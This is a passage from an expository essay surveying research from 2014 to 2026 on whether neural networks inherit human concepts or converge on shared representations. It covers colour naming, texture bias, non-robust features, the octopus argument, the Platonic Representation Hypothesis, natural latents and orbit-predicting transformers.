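The models might have memorised published data or calculated the answers from the colour codes. Marjieh and colleagues collected new human ratings for pitch and consonants, which the models could not have seen. When they shifted the tones slightly off the standard musical notes, so that a memorised table of notes would no longer help, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.92 to 0.95. When they replaced colour codes with ordinary colour names, the correlation was 0.79, and when they gave GPT-4 only the words that people associated with each colour, it was still 0.53. Showing GPT-4 the colours themselves gave 0.77,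 no better than the names.

Both the inheritance and convergence accounts predict these correlations, but a second experiment distinguishes them better. Marjieh and colleagues asked people and models to name 330 colours by choosing from a list of 15 names, in English or in Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 made this distinction when asked in Russian. Its main name was *goluboy* for 33 colours and *siniy* for 18, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers. The colours were the same in both languages, so the extra boundary must have come from Russian speakers. This is good evidence that the borders between categories are inherited, but it doesn't show where the overall arrangement of colours came from.

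GPT-4's colour names still differed from human ones. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, its English names scored 0.59 against those of English speakers, while two groups of English speakers scored about 0.74 against each other. GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its main name for 46 samples but people's main name for only 15.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that larger models came closer to human ratings of how strongly words evoke each sense, although GPT-4o rated hearing, touch and internal bodily sensations too highly. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) discusses the finer comparisons researchers have since made of what language and bodily experience each contribute to concepts.

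### What image networks learned from labels

Computer vision models learned human categories directly from image labels. ImageNet, the collection that most vision researchers used in the 2010s, pairs over a million photographs with 1,000 categories that people chose, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Each label gives the category but not the reasons for it. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, and a network can use any pattern in the pixels that helps predict it.

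Networks trained this way resembled the primate visual system in some respects. As *STSBench* recounts, Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that networks trained to recognise objects were good at predicting the activity of neurons in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Later studies matched early layers of the networks to early visual areas and deeper layers to later ones.

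Researchers usually record from a monkey's brain while the animal looks at pictures, and run the same pictures through a network. They then fit a weighted sum of one layer's outputs to each electrode's readings and test it on new pictures. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* used this method, and the best layer's predictions correlated at 0.88 with activity in inferior temporal cortex, after a correction for noise in the recordings.

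This supports the convergence account, since monkeys know nothing about dog breeds or English. But the labels came from people, whose visual systems resemble those of monkeys, which weakens the support. A network's design might also produce some of the match without any training. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* tested this with an untrained network of the same design. In most trained networks, the layer that best predicted the later of two visual areas was higher than the one that best predicted the earlier area. In the untrained network, the same layer best predicted both, so the ordering depended on training.

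In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) raised another problem by training two networks directly on human brain scans. One network predicted activity in four visual areas jointly, and it developed the step-by-step hierarchy that had made the earlier match so striking. The other predicted each area independently and did not develop the hierarchy, so a network can predict activity in these areas well without it.

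People and networks differed more in their behaviour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to give one picture the surface of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it only about 22 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a network of the same type on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and it chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time. The original preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, where texture was usually enough to get the label right. Much larger networks later narrowed the gap with people, and in 2023 Google's ViT-22B chose the shape about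 87 per cent of the time.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use patterns that, unlike texture, are invisible to people. They were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Many researchers regarded these as glitches in the networks.

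Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the correct label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right class. A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the worst possible small change to each image. Ears and tails should pass this test. A useful feature that fails it is non-robust. Ordinary training does not penalize a network for using such features.

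To find out whether non-robust features really help to classify photographs, they ran the following experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on a standard set of photographs.
2. They took each training photograph, for example a dog, and picked a new class at random, for example "cat".
3. They altered the pixels very slightly until the network classified the photograph as a cat. A person would still see a dog.
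4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat". After they had done this for the whole set, nearly every label looked wrong to a human.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs and labels alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new network classified ordinary photographs with good accuracy. It must have learned this from the faint patterns added in step 3, because only they connected the training photographs to their labels. Visible shapes could not have helped, since dog shapes had appeared under every label equally often. The same faint patterns must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats.

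A harder version replaced the random classes with a fixed rule. For example, every dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would have called real dogs cats, but the new network still did well on the correct labels.

The team also did the reverse. They trained a network to resist small alterations, then built a set of images that contained mainly the features this network used. A second network, trained on these images in the ordinary way, was much harder to fool, so the vulnerability of ordinary networks comes at least partly from the data.

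These results complicate the convergence account. An alteration that fools one network often fools another trained separately, and Ilyas and colleagues propose that this happens because both networks learned similar non-robust features. If so, the networks converged on something that people don't share. They also remark that to a classifier "a tail" is no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. The experiment also fits the new-kind account, because even a network trained on human labels can reach the human answer in a way that no human could follow.

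Later papers disputed how general the finding is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates alterations that exploit real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one network. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that both could exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful enough to support good representations in general. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes a less alien explanation, that many of these features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

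### The octopus argument

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They reasoned that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that relation.

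Their thought experiment involves two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and write to each other by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus's vague praise satisfies A, who assumes the words mean something. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and it has never intercepted a message that would help.

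Bender and Koller made both a prediction and a conceptual claim. They predicted that a system trained on form would fail when it needed to reason about an unfamiliar situation. That prediction looks much weaker now. When they gave a similar question about a bear to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, they got useless replies, but current chatbots give sensible advice. One reason is that the octopus overheard two people, while a modern model trains on the writing of many millions, including many who have written about bears.

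The conceptual claim is that even perfect replies would not show that the octopus understood them. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this with the word "tickle". A model can use the word correctly, but on this view understanding it requires connecting it to a sensation, and a model can only connect it to other words.

Some critics, quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer, reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts, and text is full of such relations. The colour and pitch studies partly support this. An octopus that listened for long enough could learn that red is closer to orange than to green without learning what red looks like.

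Another reply is that text contains indirect evidence about the world, because writers mostly state what they believe to be true. Someone who reads "The banana is yellow" learns something about bananas as well as about English. Abdou and colleagues looked for signs of this, but found that colour words that appeared more often in sentences of that form did not match human vision any better.

Some philosophers think the octopus could refer to bears without ever having met one. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" still refers to elms because others in their community can tell the two apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that language models might borrow reference from human speakers in a similar way. If this is right, a model depends on people for the meanings of its words even more than the inheritance account requires.

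Mitchell and Krakauer describe a 2022 survey that asked researchers in the field whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51 per cent said it could and 49 per cent said it could not. The conceptual claim matters less than it may seem for predicting what AI will be unable to do, because a model that met Bender and Koller's strictest description could still give A excellent advice.

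### Why improbable answers were hard

Learning from text also affected how language models performed on tasks that have nothing to do with meaning. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied language models as biologists study animals, by asking what problem shaped them. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and have better spatial memory than related birds that store fewer. Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better whenever the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

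Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, which implies that the best output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output explains the input, and the second how probable the output is in general. When someone decodes a cipher correctly, only one output can explain the input, so the second factor should have no effect. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some probability to wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first factor is 0.9 for the correct word "owl" and 0.1 for the wrong word "own". If "own" is a thousand times more likely in that sentence, multiplying the two factors favours "own" by 100 to 0.9. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models carry out this calculation, only that they should behave as if they did. GPT-4 made this mistake when it decoded a message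 ending in "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own".

Most of the cipher tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common on the internet because forums use it to hide spoilers, and a shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it. A person who can undo a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2, but the table of GPT-4's scores shows that it could not undo a shift of 2.

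| Task | More common or probable version | Score | Less common or probable version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Improbable string of words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is an improbable string | 53% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 x + 31 | 0% |
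| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

The two rows on sorting are a check on the explanation. Alphabetical order comes up in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 was much better at it. Ascending and descending order come up about equally often, and GPT-4 scored almost the same on both. The models could also spell nearly all of 1,000 test words correctly, which makes it unlikely that they failed at the ciphers because they process chunks of words instead of letters.

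When GPT-4 was largely unable to decode a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead. Asked to decode a message about a university professor by undoing a shift of 10, it gave the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula predicts this behavior when the first factor contains almost no information.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that we should treat language models as a distinct type of system and stop evaluating them as if they were humans. The pattern of failures supports the new-kind account in one respect, since how hard people find each task could not have predicted it. But the frequency of each task in human writing both predicted and caused the pattern, as the inheritance account would lead us to expect. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks were harder than others for these models, not that the models could never do them.

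A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had gone. In the original tests, o1 scored 100 per cent when forming words from the first letters of a list, the common version, and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters, the rare one. GPT-4 had scored 76 and 3 per cent.

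The preference for probable answers lasted longer. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable sentences to 47 per cent for the least. It also wrote longer chains of reasoning when the answer was improbable. The gap between common and rare tasks returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by having o1 sort words that all began with "i".

Reasoning in steps does not fully remove the problem, because the steps are also text that the model has to predict. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), a model correctly explained how to undo a shift of 3 and then decoded "udnler" as "ranker". The right answer was "rakibo", which isn't a word. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved accuracy by giving models better instructions, with larger gains for uncommon shifts. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring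 Prior Distributions* (2026) used the weakness to measure models' biases, by giving them cipher puzzles with no evidence for any particular shift and recording which shift they favored. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues suggested a simple remedy for the ciphers, which is to let the model write and run a short program that will decode "owl" as reliably as "own".

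## The hypothesis that capable networks converge, 2024 to 2026

Networks that learn from labels and text pick up human categories, but they might have reached similar categories without human help. In 2024, Huh and colleagues at MIT made the best-known case for this with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks with different training data and goals are moving towards one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows, and a good enough network recovers the objects.

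The hypothesis is that capable networks converge, and that they do so because they are modelling the same world. Most of the evidence concerns only the convergence, which could also arise because people trained the networks on similar data.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues think that more tasks, more capacity and a bias towards simple solutions all push networks towards similar representations. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them, and predicting text already involves a great many tasks.

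The argument about capacity assumes that one representation is best. Large networks can all reach it, while small ones may lack the capacity and settle on different approximations. But a large network could also fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues expect training to avoid these because it favours simple fits, and they think this preference grows with network size. The appeal to simplicity seems the least secure step, because a solution that is simple for one kind of network may be complicated for another, or for a brain.

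There was already some evidence of agreement among vision networks. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple learned adapter, and the hybrid still worked well, even when one network had learned to recognise objects and the other scenes. Huh and colleagues later compared 78 vision networks on 19 tasks. The networks that could do most of the tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from the strong ones and from each other.

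### An idealised world where convergence follows

Huh and colleagues also describe a simplified world in which they can derive convergence mathematically. This world is a sequence of separate events, z. A camera turns each event into a picture, x, and a writer turns it into a sentence, y. One network is given only the pictures and another only the sentences.

Each network is a contrastive learner. It receives two observations and has to tell whether they come from nearby moments or from moments drawn at random. Word2vec trained on nearly the same task, with words and their neighbours, and the best solution has the same form. The dot product of two embeddings should equal the PMI of the two observations, plus a constant:

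f(x₁)·f(x₂) = PMI(x₁, x₂) + c

In this world each event has exactly one picture and each picture belongs to exactly one event, so pictures occur together exactly as often as the events behind them do. The same is true of sentences. Therefore

PMI(x₁, x₂) = PMI(z₁, z₂) = PMI(y₁, y₂)

If lightning and rain occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the network trained only on text and the one trained only on images both learn log 8 for that pair. Their tables of similarities are the same apart from the constants.

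Real data do not meet the proof's assumptions. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits millions of photographs, and a photograph has many possible captions. People also leave out the obvious and write about the unusual, so how often something is described does not match how often it happens. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations, and suggest that in other cases the information the observations share limits how far networks can agree.

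The argument also has a mathematical difficulty, because not every table of numbers can be a table of dot products. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable embedding exists under a condition they call somewhat strict. It requires, among other things, that no two different events occur together more often than chance, so it would not hold in a world where lightning tends to come with rain. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they expect others can relax it.

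Ramidi and Scharp object that representations could not converge to Z, because Z is a series of events and not a representation. This counts more against the slogan than against the proof, where the networks share a well-defined table. But the table is a limited model of reality. PMI is the same in both directions, so the table records that falling barometers and storms tend to occur together, but not which causes which or whether something else causes both.

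To check this on real data, Huh and colleagues computed the PMI of colours in small photographs, using 300,000 pairs of pixels within four pixels of each other. The resulting layout of colours roughly matched both human colour perception and the layout in language models. Because the pixel result used no labels or captions, it supports convergence. The support is modest, though, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so almost any method based on them would place orange near red.

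### Measuring agreement by nearest neighbours

To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers need items that both can process, usually photographs with captions. The vision network embeds each photograph and the language network embeds its caption. For every item, the researchers list the k closest other items in each network and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. The average of these fractions is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is 1 if the two lists always contain the same items and 0 if they never overlap.

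Five invented items show how it works. To keep the distances easy to check, suppose each embedding is a single number. The vision network places the photographs at cat 0, dog 2, wolf 3, car 8 and bus 10. The language network places the captions at wolf 0, dog 4, cat 5, car 9 and bus 11, so that cats and dogs are close together as pets. With k = 2:

| Item | Closest two in the vision network | Closest two in the language network | Overlap |
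|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Car | bus, wolf | bus, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Bus | car, wolf | car, cat | 1 of 2 |

The score is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.7. This is only 0.2 above the average for two unrelated networks, which is k ÷ (n − 1) = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The measure also ignores order and distance. The dog scores 1 because the wolf and the cat are on both networks' lists, even though one network places the dog closer to the wolf and the other places it closer to the cat.

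Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, which gives a chance score of about 0.01. They compared three families of language models with several kinds of vision network. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that matched the vision networks better also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. More detailed captions increased the match between language models and vision networks.

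The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours were the same, although this was some 16 times what chance would give. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They had also tried a stricter measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' similarities across all pairs of items, and found only a weak trend. They argue that it may not matter whether networks agree on exactly how different an orange is from Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but they settled on the nearest-neighbour measure after CKA had given a less favourable result.

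### Correcting for the size of the networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can appear to agree more even when they have nothing in common. Larger networks usually have longer embeddings, and longer embeddings raise the CKA similarity score even when they are unrelated. The score for unrelated embeddings is above zero and grows roughly in proportion to d ÷ n, where d is the embedding length and n is the number of items. In the original comparison, the longest embeddings had eight times as many numbers as there were pictures.

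Larger networks also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, whose score tends to rise with the number of comparisons even if the scores are random. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers produce 288 scores, and two with 40 and 80 layers produce 3,200.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each photograph had the wrong one, and repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times and took τ, the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceeded. They then converted the real score, s, into

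(s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

and counted anything below zero as zero. For example, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.125 if τ is 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and at 0.45 after it, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. Other measures of overall layout changed in the same way. The nearest-neighbour score barely changed, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. When they compared the distances between nearby items, instead of only which items were neighbours, they found no agreement beyond chance.

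They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on a common map. They call this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same map would also have the same neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to neighbour overlap, and that researchers have not agreed on what networks are supposed to converge on.

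### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

A picture's nearest neighbour in a collection of 1,024 may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only one other car, any good network will match a car to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far larger collections. In one example, a vision network and a language model find good but different matches for a car. The vision network finds a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

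The score at k = 10 for DINOv2, a vision network from Meta, and a small language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Most of the matches that the researchers inspected at large scale were near-duplicate pictures. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so the difficulty of agreeing on ten neighbours out of 15 million does not by itself explain the fall. Finer distinctions were therefore stable within each kind of network and mostly different between the two kinds.

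Agreement held steady when the researchers increased k with the size of the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent of pictures. The Aristotelian result used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 per cent and corresponds to 10,000 neighbours in a collection of a million. The "local" agreement that survived the correction for network size is therefore closer to agreement about broad categories. Likewise, in a collection of a million pictures, the original trend with capability disappears when k is 10 and returns when k is 10,000.

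Koepke and colleagues also used the original 1,024 pictures to test whether the trend continued in newer language models. The models' agreement with DINOv2, a vision network, levelled off as their scores on tests of reasoning and general knowledge rose. The trend partly continued when the models were compared by their scores on older tests of text prediction and common sense. All of these comparisons used versions of DINOv2, so agreement might level off at a higher point with a better vision network.

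Short captions might explain the disagreement, since a language model gets no information about a car's pose if the caption omits it. The researchers therefore used an AI model to write much longer descriptions of 1,000 categories of photographs. Agreement rose at first but stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. Vision and language networks reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision networks on a measure dominated by the broad layout, but only 51 to 58 per cent on one that graded the similarity of every pair. Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular species perceives it.

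The measurements support convergence on coarse categories, but not on a single representation. This is consistent with the convergence account, which requires similar concepts, not identical ones. Its defenders still have to explain why any capable learner would share those concepts, because showing that these networks do is not enough.

### Natural abstractions and natural latents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has worked since about 2020 on a reason why capable networks might converge. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most of the detail in a physical system has no effect far away, that a small summary captures the part that does, and that many kinds of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, including the ones behind everyday human words. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of moving molecules, but someone across the room mostly needs to know its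 temperature and pressure.

With David Lorell, Wentworth later defined such summaries precisely, in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. In its simplest form, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
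- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 2,000 times, and X₁ and X₂ are the first and second thousand tosses. The coin's bias approximately meets both conditions. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second thousand tosses from the first, and can estimate the bias fairly accurately from either batch alone if they don't know it. The complete record of all 2,000 tosses satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because nobody can work out one batch from the other. Whether the coin favours heads usually satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because the first batch still gives information about how strongly the coin is biased, which helps predict the second.

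The central result is that any redundant variable is a function of any mediating variable. To prove this in the exact case, suppose R is redundant, meaning it can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Suppose also that M is a mediator, meaning X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is known. Then the value of R computed from X₁ and the value computed from X₂ are also independent once M is known. But these values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so R is fixed once M is known.

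Two observers can make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. If both variables are natural latents, each is both redundant and a mediator, so each is a function of the other, and the observers can translate between them. Wentworth and Lorell show that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation. If the conditions hold only approximately, the translation is approximate too. The uncertainty left in the redundant variable R once the mediator M is known cannot exceed the sum of three errors: the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given M, the uncertainty left in R given X₁, and the uncertainty left in R given X₂.

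The theorem establishes what follows if natural latents exist, but not that "dog" is one or that a learner would find it. Wentworth and Lorell offer informal arguments for those claims. The natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it when predicting one thing from another. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that cannot rely on any single input should tend to keep track of it.

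The main critique, *Natural Abstractions* by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), predates this version of the theory. It proves several of Wentworth's earlier results and separates two claims that readers often treated as one. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and the second is that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Redundant information could be a good definition of abstractions even if the first claim were false.

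They also found gaps in the theory. One theorem shows that when a message passes through an endless chain of intermediaries, each part of it is eventually either preserved perfectly or lost, but real chains are finite. The theorems also described which information an abstraction contains but not how a mind would encode it, and the definitions depended on how someone first divides the world into variables. After more than three years of work, there had been no major experiments.

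Wentworth agreed with much of this and later said that finite systems had proved harder than he expected. The error bounds of 2025 at least partly address that difficulty. He disagreed about the choice of variables, because physical effects travel between neighbouring regions of space, and he thought this gave a strongly preferred way to divide the world. The critics doubted that this was enough. Physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, a sensible choice of variables that nevertheless mixes distant regions together. A later essay, *Abstractions are not Natural*, rejects the hypothesis itself, arguing that useful abstractions depend on the observer.

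The theory fits the measurements of Koepke and colleagues surprisingly well. If X₁ is a photograph of a car and X₂ is its caption, the presence of the car can be recovered from either one. The car's exact pose can usually be recovered only from the photograph, so it fails the redundancy condition and there is no reason to expect agreement about it. But people choose what goes into a caption, so their choices partly determine which information is redundant. This brings back the question of whether networks inherit human concepts.

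### Shared data as a rival explanation

The networks in these studies shared much more than the physical world, because people had shaped their training data. People took most of the photographs, framed them around things they cared about and wrote the captions. Much of this material came from the same internet. Koepke and colleagues remark that one would expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement about categories, and this would explain their results without Z. Even a vision network that never saw a caption learned from pictures that people had composed, for example by putting a dog in the middle.

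The networks also have similar designs. Most of the language models and many of the vision networks are transformers, so a preference for simple solutions would push them towards what is simple for a transformer. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers often want AI to work like a person, and that they tend to keep designs that run well on the available chips. Either habit could produce convergence towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

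Among the vision networks in the original study, CLIP networks, which had trained on pictures with captions, agreed most with language models. Their agreement fell after further training on ImageNet's labels. So the kind of human material a network learns from affects how much it agrees with other networks, though this does not show that it explains all of the agreement. A stronger test would compare a network trained on ordinary photographs with one trained on images that no person had selected, such as those from a camera on a drifting buoy. If the two still agreed on categories, shared human choices could not be the reason.

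Even if networks do converge, they need not converge on human concepts. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) treat whether networks converge and whether they share our concepts as separate questions, since two independently trained networks could learn the same distinction while people had no adequate way to describe it. The faint patterns that let image networks recognise cats, and that seem to carry over from one network to another, may be an example. Natural latents do not rule this out either, because two machines with sensors that people lack could share a natural latent over what those sensors record, and people would have no word for it.

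Measures of similarity also cannot establish what a representation stands for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a network sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Its correlations with the pictures are the same either way. The paper suggests researchers need to look at how a network uses a representation in a task.

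### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a test of this kind in a setting where the right concept is well known. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance r between them:

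F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

The same force also explains tides and falling objects, which Kepler's ellipses do not explain. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would make the same step from the orbits to the force behind them.

The researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, using a small share of the correct answers. This should have been easy for a network that already represented the state of the system in Newton's terms, because the force follows from the masses and the distance.

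The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used software to search for a formula that fitted the predictions, and it returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which does not include distance. These results show that the network's predictions had no consistent relation to mass and distance. They do not show that the network had adopted the formulas as laws, since the search program has to return something. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in every sample.

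The team found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves. This is a problem for the convergence account, because near-perfect prediction was not enough to produce the concept that explains the data.

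The best reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, two adjacent bins were as unrelated as two random words, so the network had to learn the geometry of space from examples. It learned that geometry only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read positions off its embeddings, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that cannot recover distances reliably is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

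They trained new networks on ordinary continuous coordinates, using a simpler set of orbits, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted better but still did not learn Newton's force. Instead, a network given the previous 100 positions in effect found Kepler's solution. It represented the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, which probes could read off with an R² of about 0.998. When the researchers gave a network only the last two positions, it represented the force, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network given 100 positions.

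A standard approximation shows why two positions make such a difference. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt is the time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt²

The network already has both positions, so it only has to work out a, the gravitational force divided by the planet's mass. The researchers did not tell the network about gravity, but they removed the easier alternative of fitting an ellipse by giving it too few positions to do so. Their evidence also comes from probes, so it does not meet Vafa and colleagues' requirement of showing that the network would apply the force to a new task.

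Both solutions correctly describe the same orbits, but the Keplerian network predicted further ahead with less error. The orbit's shape and timing even form a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, because any long enough stretch of the track reveals them and, once we know them, seeing one stretch doesn't help us predict another. In this experiment, a limit on the network's memory determined which concept it learned from the same orbits. That supports a weaker version of convergence, in which learners with similar limits and similar tasks reach similar concepts. But human limits differ from those of a transformer that can look back over thousands of observations.

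Huh and colleagues could answer that they claim convergence only for systems that do many tasks well, and that a network that predicts only orbits can rely on a shortcut. If the network also had to predict pendulums, tides and falling stones, the dimensions of an ellipse would help little with most of them, and a common law of gravity might become the simplest solution. Neither team trained a network on such a mixture.

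## What human language supplies to a learning machine: the arguments of 2025 and 2026

A network that learned to predict planetary orbits represented Newton's force well only when researchers limited its input to the last two positions. Most people who know Newton's law learned it from a teacher or a book, and a language model learns it from text. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers asked how much of AI's ability comes from borrowing human knowledge in this way, and what a machine would lack without it.

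### Why predicting words worked better than predicting video

The most capable AI came from learning to predict text, not video, even though predicting the next frame of a film seems much like predicting the next word of a sentence. Levine, who works on robot learning, took this as a clue to what language models had learned.

Levine argues that the success of language models may not show that people learn in a similar way, because a network could copy the conclusions people wrote down without having the learning method that produced them. The case for similarity resembles the case for Hooke's law, which makes a spring's pull proportional to its stretch. Physicists accept the law because such a simple formula predicts so much. If an equally simple learning method reproduces many of the mind's abilities, perhaps the mind uses that method too. But if prediction were enough by itself, training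 models to predict video should also have produced those abilities, and it has not.

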